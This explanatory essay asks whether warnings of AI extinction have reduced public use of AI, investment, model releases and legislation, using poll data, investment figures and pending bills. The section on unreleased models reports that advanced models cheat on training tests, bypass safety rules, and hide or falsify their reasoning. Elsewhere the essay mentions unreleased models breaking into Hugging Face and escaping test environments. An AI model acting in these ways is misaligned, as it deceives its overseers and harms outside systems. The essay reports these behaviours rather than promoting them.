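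| Year | More concerned than excited about AI (%) | Concerned that AI will end the human race (%) | AI does more harm than good (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | – | – |
| 2022 | 38 | – | – |
| 2023 | 52 | 46 (April), 43 (November) | 40 |
| 2024 | 51 | 36 (November–December) | – |
| 2025 | 50 | 37 (March), 43 (June) | 31 |
| 2026 | 52 | – | 39 |

Concern about extinction was slightly lower six months after the extinction statement than before it, and lower still a year later. Pew's measure of general concern did not change over this period, so something other than fear of extinction was probably sustaining it. The fall also suggests that fear raised by a warning can fade, which is a problem for step 1. But YouGov first asked about extinction after the pause letter, so the letter may have raised the April figure.

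Concern about extinction has since become politically divided. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups could hear the same warnings, so a warning's effect seems to depend partly on the audience, as it did in Engagious's July test.

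Better evidence for step 1 came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026), and his warning spread around the world. In a YouGov poll of Americans from 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported British polling that followed a week of such warnings.

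These polls came days after the warning, rather than months after as in 2023, so other events had less time to affect the results. But the summer's AI incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, were still recent and could also have influenced the answers. A poll taken two weeks after a resignation cannot show whether the fear will last.

### What people say they are afraid of

Jobs are the leading concern in most polls. McClain and Park report that 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, while 5 per cent expect more. In Britain, a survey of 2,000 adults in April 2026 found that 57 per cent expected widespread unemployment and 22 per cent thought AI would destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest (King's College London, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, 2026).

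Many people also fear for their relationships, their children and their own minds. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), 72 per cent agreed that AI threatens human connection, and the same share expected fewer job opportunities. When YouGov asked Americans about the effects of technology in general early in 2026, 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation, 83 per cent about privacy and 79 per cent about children's development, compared with 41 per cent who were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

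The gap is wider when counting only people who are very concerned. In June 2025, 63 per cent of Americans were very concerned about deepfakes and 49 per cent about AI diminishing human creativity and drive, but only 16 per cent about AI causing extinction.

Data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, are a newer worry. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29 per cent of people named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern about AI, 24 per cent named blackouts and 21 per cent named job losses. Including two answers about electricity tends to increase the total share of people who choose it, but the result still shows that public worries can be very different from those in the open letters.

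Loss of control is the common fear closest to the existential warnings. SmarterArticles quotes a Yahoo News survey from October 2025 in which 63 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), about 70 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 59 per cent that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. Even so, 45 per cent thought it would make life better for the average person, while 35 per cent thought it would make life worse. A century of science fiction has contributed to this unease, and the warnings may well have done so too.

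In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults, without suggesting any answers, to list three things that could most plausibly wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. After weighting the responses to match the population, it estimated that 9 per cent would mention AI. Climate change came first at 58 per cent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42 per cent. Asteroids and other cosmic events also ranked above AI, at 25 per cent. Earlier surveys using the same method found that about 7 per cent mentioned AI in the United States and 11 per cent in the Netherlands.

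Even 9 per cent is too high an estimate of how often people worry about extinction from AI, because the researchers had already told participants to think about extinction. The figure also predates the warnings of September 2026.

Pollsters get much higher figures when they name AI themselves. About 17 per cent of people chose AI when YouGov offered a list of possible causes of extinction. In the Yahoo survey, 53 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. When YouGov asked Britons directly, 75 per cent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

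One YouGov result from April 2023 helps explain the spread. The company first asked Americans whether they were concerned about the human race ending, without naming a cause, and 43 per cent were. Later in the same poll, 46 per cent were concerned about AI ending it and 66 per cent about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned about AI ending the human race should also be concerned about it ending at all. Naming a vivid cause evidently made people more likely to say they were concerned.

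Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons why people so rarely mention AI unprompted. They may not have thought of it but find it plausible once someone raises it, or they may think of it but fear looking silly. Either way, a fear that people express mainly when a pollster asks is unlikely to determine what they do day to day. The magazine The Argument polled American voters in May and June 2026 and found that about a quarter thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent ranked AI among their two most important issues. One of the magazine's contributors warned that a crisis could change this quickly.

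### Whether AI companies frighten their own customers

Some observers blame the industry for the public's hostility. Bobby Duffy, who directs the Policy Institute at King's College London, said it was "perhaps no surprise" that people were fearful when Dario Amodei had predicted that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. In the King's survey, 56 per cent of the public agreed with that prediction, while only 25 per cent believed the World Economic Forum's forecast that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaced by 2030. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports a related argument that people become desperate when they keep hearing that AI is both disruptive and inevitable.

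Duffy's explanation is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it. People who agreed with the prediction when a pollster read it to them may have held the same view before Amodei made it. In 2021, four years before his prediction, Pew found that job losses were among Americans' main reasons for concern about AI.

People who believe the prediction are not always hostile to AI. British employers were slightly more likely than the public to agree with Amodei, at 59 per cent, yet 92 per cent of them use AI somewhere in their organisation. Employers tend to see the disruption as something they will manage, while employees may see it as outside their control.

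If Duffy is right, much of the hostility comes from forecasts about employment and would persist even if nobody mentioned extinction again. That would weaken the charge against existential warnings. It would not clear everyone who makes them, because Amodei has made both kinds of prediction and the public may not distinguish between them.

Other writers also complain that talk of extinction advertises the companies' products. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that such talk has not hurt business. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the prospect of extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Solnit noted with some exasperation in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026) that some people even took Coxon's resignation for a publicity stunt. She thought the reaction showed how deeply people distrust everyone in the industry.

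Distrust of AI companies is different from stigma against AI tools. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported in October that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI firms. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, another poll published the same month, found that half of Britons used AI every week. People are often willing to use the products of companies they dislike, such as banks and airlines.

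### More users, many of them worried

In February 2026, 49 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 33 per cent in 2024. The rise is probably real, although Pew Research Center changed its question in between. In 2024 it asked people whether they had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of them (*About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). The share of workers who use AI in their jobs rose from 16 to 21 per cent over the same period, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*.

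The companies' own figures are larger and growing quickly. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users across its products on 29 September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, said the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*). Many people use both companies' products, so the totals overlap, and a monthly count includes people who open an app only once.

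One recent survey, however, found that AI use fell. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed Americans in February and March and again in June and July. The share who used AI nearly every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent, and the share who never used it rose from 16 to 21 per cent. A change in who answered is unlikely to explain the drop, because 1,241 of the 1,320 people in the second round had also taken part in the first. Summer holidays might explain it, since students are heavy users. The drop came before Coxon's resignation, so his warning cannot have caused it.

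Concern and use can rise together partly because they are about different things. Pew asks about AI's effect on daily life in general, while someone deciding whether to use a chatbot is thinking about their own letter or spreadsheet. In the King's survey, 69 per cent of workers worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, but 55 per cent were not worried about losing their own jobs to AI. In the Yahoo survey, 85 per cent of chatbot users found them at least somewhat helpful, although most respondents thought AI would probably destroy humanity.

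Fear of extinction also gives people no self-interested reason to give up a chatbot. If superintelligent AI is going to kill everyone, a customer who cancels her subscription will be no safer, and she will lose the use of the chatbot in the meantime. She gains more by cancelling if she fears that the company will misuse her data, because she then has less data at risk. Some people may still refuse to use chatbots on principle, as others refuse to fly.

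Many people also feel they have little choice. Nearly half of the British public would rather avoid AI altogether, but more people expect to use it in future than expect not to, by 43 to 26 per cent. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a separate survey of 2,055 British adults, in which 70 per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. When people feel they can't avoid AI, their use of it is weak evidence that they approve of it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 per cent of Americans use AI for research, but only 21 per cent trust its output most or almost all of the time.

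Frequent users of AI tools have often been more worried about extinction than non-users. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Age explains at least part of this difference, since young adults use the tools more and were twice as likely as people over 65 to be concerned. Still, if step 3 were right, we would expect the most frightened people to avoid AI tools.

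### Why growth does not settle the matter

Chatbot use can grow even if warnings about extinction deter some people. Suppose that 53 per cent of American adults would have been using chatbots by February 2026 if nobody had mentioned extinction. The warnings would then have deterred about ten million American adults, even though Pew's figures show use rising from 33 to 49 per cent. The warnings may equally have increased use by publicising the technology.

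Comparing groups would be more informative than looking at the total. Since 2023, concern about extinction has risen by 19 points among American liberals and not at all among conservatives. If this concern deters people from using AI, use should have grown more slowly among liberals than among otherwise similar conservatives. Researchers would need to adjust for age, education and occupation, which surveys routinely record.

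Comparisons between countries give the critics some support. Across the 32 countries covered by Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 50 per cent of people were nervous about products that use AI and 51 per cent were excited. In Britain, 62 per cent were nervous and 29 per cent were excited. Britons were also less likely than the average respondent to use AI tools they did not fully trust (50 per cent against 63 per cent) and less likely to say that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives. Britain therefore does seem both more nervous about AI and more cautious in using it. But Ipsos links Britain's mood to data protection, bias and a feeling that AI has not lived up to the hype, and using AI less may also keep people nervous about it.

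### What trying a chatbot does to opinions

An experiment from July 2023 supports that last possibility. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three tasks like those people do at work: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to use it.

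Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. On average, using ChatGPT did not change how much they feared for their own jobs, but it made them more supportive of government retraining schemes.

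A critic could use this to strengthen the charge. If a warning stops someone from trying AI, she also misses the experience that would have reassured her, so she keeps avoiding it. Everyone in the experiment already had an account, though only 30 per cent used ChatGPT weekly, so the effect may be larger among complete beginners.

National polls suggest that the reassurance is limited or does not last. The share of American adults using chatbots grew by about half between 2024 and 2026, but Pew's measure of concern did not fall. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London and a co-author of the study on limiting AI use, said that technology companies often assume the people who know a product best will like it most. In that study, Generation Z were more likely than older people both to use AI regularly and to limit their use.

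People who worry less about AI after using it do not always understand the risk better. Someone who improves an email with ChatGPT learns a good deal about whether it is useful for emails, but almost nothing about whether engineers will be able to control a far more capable system. Her lower estimate of the threat to humanity may be no better founded than the higher one it replaced.

### People who refuse

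About half of American adults never use a chatbot. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked non-users about five possible reasons.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason (%) | Major or minor reason (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60 | 83 |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54 | 79 |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 45 | 76 |
| Don't know how to use them | 29 | 55 |
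| Think others will judge them | 3 | 14 |

The survey did not list fear of extinction as a reason, so it cannot show how many people avoid chatbots because of it. Some of those who said they were "not interested" may have had a larger objection that they did not state. Still, privacy and accuracy are complaints about chatbots as they exist now, and a person can hold them without having heard of superintelligence, so they are criticism of the technology rather than spillover from concern about existential risk.

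If AI were strongly stigmatised, people would fear being stigmatised by association, as residents of Goiânia were. But the last row shows that only 3 per cent of non-users gave other people's judgement as a major reason for not using chatbots, which suggests that AI carried no such stigma in February 2026. Social pressure could still matter more in particular settings, such as among artists or students. People who fear being judged may also use chatbots in secret, and Pew would have counted them as users.

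Americans aged 65 and over are the most likely to avoid chatbots, with 77 per cent never using them, compared with 34 per cent of those under 30. They were also the least concerned about AI ending humanity, at 30 per cent in April 2023, half the share among the young. Older people are often slow to adopt new technology for reasons unconnected with fear, so this does not disprove that existential fear deters some people, but such fear is unlikely to explain most of the refusal in the United States.

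The British evidence is similar. King's College London surveyed adults in June 2026 and found that 42 per cent deliberately limited their use of AI. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance, at 29 per cent, followed by a preference for working as they already did, at 22 per cent. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster, found that lack of trust was the biggest barrier to adoption (Milmo, 2025, *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank*). That lack of trust could include fear of catastrophe as well as fear of wrong answers.

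Employers were more specific about what stood in the way of wider use. Thirty-five per cent named errors and bias, 30 per cent cost and 25 per cent a lack of skills. Such doubts often come from experience. Among British workers who use AI, 65 per cent had run into problems with its output, most often factual errors. Among university students, the figure was at least 85 per cent, and nearly a third had come across made-up sources, quotations or statistics.

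None of these surveys asked doctors or teachers why they refuse AI, although their refusal could deny its benefits to many patients and students. The closest evidence concerns public opinion of AI in their fields. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that people tend to support it where it adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust it where it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. Biały and colleagues also noted that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the studies, which is one reason so little is known about whether fear of it spreads to narrower tools.

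Americans are also more optimistic about AI in medicine than in other fields. In a 2024 Pew survey quoted by The Next Web, 44 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 24 per cent for education and 23 per cent for jobs. About a fifth of chatbot users ask for medical advice, and *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports growing use of AI for questions about people's own health. Americans seem to judge AI by what they expect it to do in each field. If fear of extinction were turning them against every kind of AI, support for medical uses should be suffering too.

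## Effects on investment, model releases and law

Step 3 of the charge could hold even while the number of users rises, if warnings about existential risk lead investors, companies or lawmakers to hold back useful tools. Investors show little sign of doing so. Companies and the American government did delay some frontier models in 2026, but by weeks or a couple of months, and mainly because of hacking.

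### Investment before and after the warnings

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives figures for worldwide corporate investment in AI since 2013. They cover acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding and public share offerings. The table shows these figures alongside some of the main warnings.

| Year | Corporate investment in AI ($ billion) | Warnings |
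|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 19.0 | Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | 25.4 | Open letter on AI safety, with Musk and Hawking among the signatories |
| 2016 | 33.8 | – |
| 2017 | 53.7 | – |
| 2018 | 79.6 | – |
| 2019 | 103.3 | – |
| 2020 | 221.9 | – |
| 2021 | 360.7 | – |
| 2022 | 253.3 | – |
| 2023 | 201.0 | Pause letter (March), extinction statement (May) |
| 2024 | 253.0 | – |
| 2025 | 581.7 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September), *Statement on Superintelligence* (October) |

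Annual investment grew nearly 23-fold between 2015 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. It fell only in 2022 and 2023. The decline began when interest rates rose and money became scarce for technology companies in general, a year before the two most famous warnings came out in spring 2023. Acquisitions accounted for three-quarters of the 2023 fall, while private funding dropped by less than $9 billion. Investment then rose by 26 per cent in 2024 and by 130 per cent in 2025. The data end before 2026, so they don't cover the period after Jacob Coxon's resignation that year.

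These figures are hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's claim if he meant that doom talk has a large effect on investment. They cannot rule out a small effect, because nobody could detect a 5 per cent difference in a series that more than doubled in a year. But if investment in 2025 would have been 5 per cent higher without the warnings, the loss would be $29 billion, more than all private investment in medical, pharmaceutical and biotech AI.

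Huang was also talking specifically about investment that makes AI safer and more useful. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* criticised him for never explaining how investing more in AI infrastructure would make anyone safer. The Stanford figures don't show whether spending on safety is rising or falling, because their largest category combines infrastructure, models, research and governance.

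On the same podcast, Huang asked why people in the industry were urging governments "to create regulations to suffocate startups". Start-ups did not appear short of funding in 2025. Stanford HAI counted 71 per cent more newly funded AI companies than in 2024, and the number of private deals worth less than $50 million rose from 2,951 to 4,464. Most of the money still went to a few very large companies, and 28 deals exceeded a billion dollars.

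Comparing places is fairer than looking at a world total, and a crude comparison also counts against Huang's view. Most of the company heads who have warned of extinction are in the United States, where private investment in AI grew by 160 per cent in 2025, compared with 32 per cent in China and 7 per cent in Europe. But the United States also attracts investors for other reasons, and the figures leave out much of the Chinese government's spending. The comparison shows at most that heavy investment in AI can coexist with a great deal of alarm about it.

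Share prices might give a sharper answer, because they respond to news within hours. Economists use a method called an event study, which compares a company's return on the day of some news with the return that the rest of the market would lead one to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the company's shares usually move with the market, and α is their usual daily return when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from returns in the preceding months. If a chip maker has a β of 2 and an α of about zero, and the market falls by 1 per cent on the day of a warning, its shares should fall by 2 per cent. If they fall by 5 per cent, the abnormal return is −3 per cent, which the warning may have caused.

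The week of Coxon's resignation shows how hard it would be to do an event study well. He posted his warning on the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026. Bill Gates had just warned that AI would wipe out countless jobs, as Axios reported. On Thursday, Huang dismissed such fears at the Goldman Sachs conference and acknowledged that his own investment decisions move other companies' shares. It would be hard to tell which of these events had caused any fall in share prices on Wednesday or recovery on Friday. Event studies also work only for publicly traded companies, which excludes most start-ups, including those in medicine.

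### What medical AI received

Total investment in AI can rise while investment in the fields that critics care about most falls. In 2025 private investors put $11.8 billion into AI for medicine and health care, $10.6 billion into pharmaceutical AI and $4.8 billion into biotech AI, together about 8 per cent of private investment in AI. Educational technology received $1.4 billion. The category that includes infrastructure and models received $143.2 billion, and Stanford HAI found that it had grown more steeply in recent years than any other.

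The largest sums went to the systems the warnings are about, which is odd if fear was driving investors. An investor who took the warnings seriously would have moved money from frontier models to narrow tools that nobody expects to cause a catastrophe, while one who had come to fear everything called AI would have cut funding for both.

Medical AI may still have received less investment than it otherwise would have. But frontier laboratories compete with medical start-ups for capital, chips and engineers, so the AI boom seems a more likely cause of any shortfall than concern about existential risk.

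Public-interest projects are harder to assess. A program that reads chest X-rays in rural clinics may depend on grants and public budgets, which data on corporate investment leave out. If donors who fear extinction moved grants from global health to AI safety, such projects would lose money even as total corporate investment kept rising. Testing for this would require comparing the same donors' grants before and after they became worried.

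### Whether fear attracts money

Some of the largest AI companies exist partly because their founders were afraid of AI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit intended to develop powerful AI for the benefit of humanity, with Elon Musk among its main backers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, led its first funding round.

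Later investors had more commercial motives. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. Neither could have raised that much without products that people pay for. Still, some of the first money for two of the leading frontier developers came from people who were worried about AI.

Some critics call the warnings a sales technique. According to Gizmodo, there is "zero doubt" that companies use talk of society-wide risk as marketing, since it makes a product seem full of potential and implies that its makers should stay in charge of it. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) thinks that Coxon and his colleagues believe their warnings, but that the warnings set off another round of hype anyway. He also cites the financial columnist Matt Levine, who has repeatedly pointed out that Sam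 Altman's line about technology so powerful it might end the world is a very good sales pitch.

Ball combines the two views. He argues that technology companies spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and did it so well that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

The usual reply is that the people giving the warnings have made sacrifices for them. Coxon wrote that his was "not a marketing stunt", and he gave up a very well-paid job to deliver it. Karpf expects him to find another one in AI safety soon. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Asking for help in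 slowing a product down is a strange way to advertise it, although a company loses nothing by asking until a government acts on the request.

Sincerity matters for judging the people involved, but a warning can attract investors or frighten customers whether or not it is sincere. A more useful test is whether companies that warn loudly do worse than similar ones that don't. Anthropic has warned as loudly as any, and its annualised revenue had reached about $19 billion around the start of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $25 billion. When Anthropic floated on the stock market that autumn, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the occasion to repeat his call for pacing AI development, which he probably wouldn't have done if he expected it to drive shareholders away. The warnings may not have contributed to Anthropic's success, but they clearly haven't prevented it.

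### Who waited for Mythos

Companies can also withhold a finished model from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. According to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

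The general public therefore waited about two months. That gave the selected organisations time to look for weaknesses in their software before anybody else could use a model of this class against them, and gave Anthropic time to build its safeguards. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them.

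If Epoch AI is right, there was good reason for some delay, because attackers need to exploit flaws. The benefit to defenders is less certain, because they most need to find flaws. The delay was also short compared with the advance, since by Epoch AI's measure the public still got the model about five months ahead of the trend.

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, described this as removing the public's access to the models. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export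 controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, so this second wait lasted 19 days.

OpenAI's customers also had to wait for GPT-5.6. At the government's request, the company released it on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners. Altman called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. The government approved a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July.

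Only weeks earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress argues that he ended up with a licensing system in practice. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries more about secrecy and favouritism. A president with this power could approve one company's model and delay its rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. Unchecked official discretion is therefore a possible harm of restriction, in addition to the delay that critics of the warnings usually cite.

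Fear of extinction seems to have played little direct part in any of this. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, observes that the administration had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI, and had mostly tried to override state safety laws. Years of warnings about superintelligence had not moved officials, who changed their approach only after Anthropic announced how skilled its model Mythos was at hacking.

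There is an indirect connection, though, since Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities partly because its leaders worry about catastrophe. A company without that worry might have released Mythos in April and found out about its hacking abilities afterwards.

The restrictions also had little effect on other AI systems. They applied to the models with the dangerous ability, and hospitals could keep using AI to read scans. The safeguards on Fable 5 come closest to an unfair burden, because a student who asks an innocent question about computer security may get an answer from a weaker model.

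### Models that stay inside the companies

The next delay before a release could be much longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes debates inside the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and many employees no longer believe that anyone can release them safely. Some think researchers will fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

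The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on the tests, sometimes by bypassing their safety rules. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or written a misleading version.

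This time the motive matches the warnings. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If the companies withhold such models for years, critics will have their clearest example of existential concern keeping a technology from the public. Even then, the concern wouldn't work in the way the charge describes, because it comes from employees who know how the models behave in tests, and it would have the same effect if the public had never heard of superintelligence. Withholding the models also wouldn't be spillover, because they are the systems the warnings are about.

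Some benefits of unreleased models still reach the public. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which anybody can now read. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. One proposal is for companies to keep their strongest models private and offer products that use them for business, science and mathematics. A small laboratory or a hospital would get only what the companies chose to offer, and could not try the model on a problem of its own.

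Withholding a model doesn't remove the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. If a company trained ever stronger models and never released them, the public would miss many of the benefits and much of the risk would remain.

So far there has been more debate than delay. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, to allow for more security. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit and release the models anyway, which is the opposite of what the critics fear.

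### Three bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

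| Bill | What the government could block | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model that lacks prior approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous, growth in capabilities beyond a set rate, and AI research with too little human oversight | Government evaluators inside the companies |

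The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before it sold them, which answers the objection that an unreleased model can still do harm. Hashim and colleagues think its rules on human oversight would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

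All three bills concern frontier models, so the makers of a program that reads mammograms would not need approval under them. A hospital that relied on a general-purpose model might have to wait for the next version. The length of the wait would depend on how fast the evaluators worked, and the only precedents so far are the two-week and three-week delays of June 2026.

Small companies may also be exempt. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such a threshold partly answers Huang's complaint about suffocating start-ups, although a successful start-up would soon exceed it.

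The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act gave their reasons in a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said developers should show they had done their homework. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, mentioned both "recent AI incidents" and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". The warnings therefore had some influence on Beyer, but none of the three mentioned extinction.

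Similarly, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By contrast, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds directly to *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It owes more to a warning than any of the other bills do, and its main purpose is to have a federal centre track how far AI can improve itself.

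Coxon's resignation led to a burst of activity. A week later, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

On 29 September the White House unveiled an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, six frontier developers took part, and the administration may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. The task force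 behind the accord has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Within three months, the most intense public alarm about extinction so far had led to audits, draft bills and a voluntary accord.

### Rules already in force

Worry about catastrophe has produced some laws, all of them in US states. The first serious attempt, California's SB 1047, would have made developers liable for certain harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the next round of state bills as partly a response to the controversy over SB 1047. The sponsors of those bills dropped liability and focused on transparency.

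California then adopted SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also lists an Illinois law, SB 315. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about a hundred times the computing used for the protein model ESM3, so it does not cover biologists' specialised tools.

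The wording of these state laws reflects concern about existential risk fairly closely. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the incidents they cover include a model using deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls. But the laws mostly require companies to document and report what they do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds an emerging consensus on rules of this kind, which have developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. It also describes a shift from 2023, when OpenAI was openly calling for licences, to later concern about overregulation. That shift would be hard to explain if the warnings of 2023 had led to widespread, lasting bans.

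Lawmakers have had reasons other than existential risk for regulating the chatbots that children use. California passed SB 243 in 2025, after teenagers had died following long conversations with chatbots. The law covers companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine.

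Supporters of these protections sometimes see federal frontier bills as a threat to them. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that the consumer group Public Citizen called the Great American AI Act "disastrous" because it did nothing about fraud, discrimination, deepfakes or young people's mental health and would have stopped states from acting. This gives some support to the complaint that catastrophic risk draws legislators' attention away from present harms, although experiments found no consistent sign of this effect in individuals. The revised FRONTIER Act and its two competing bills leave stronger state laws in place, which removes much of the problem.

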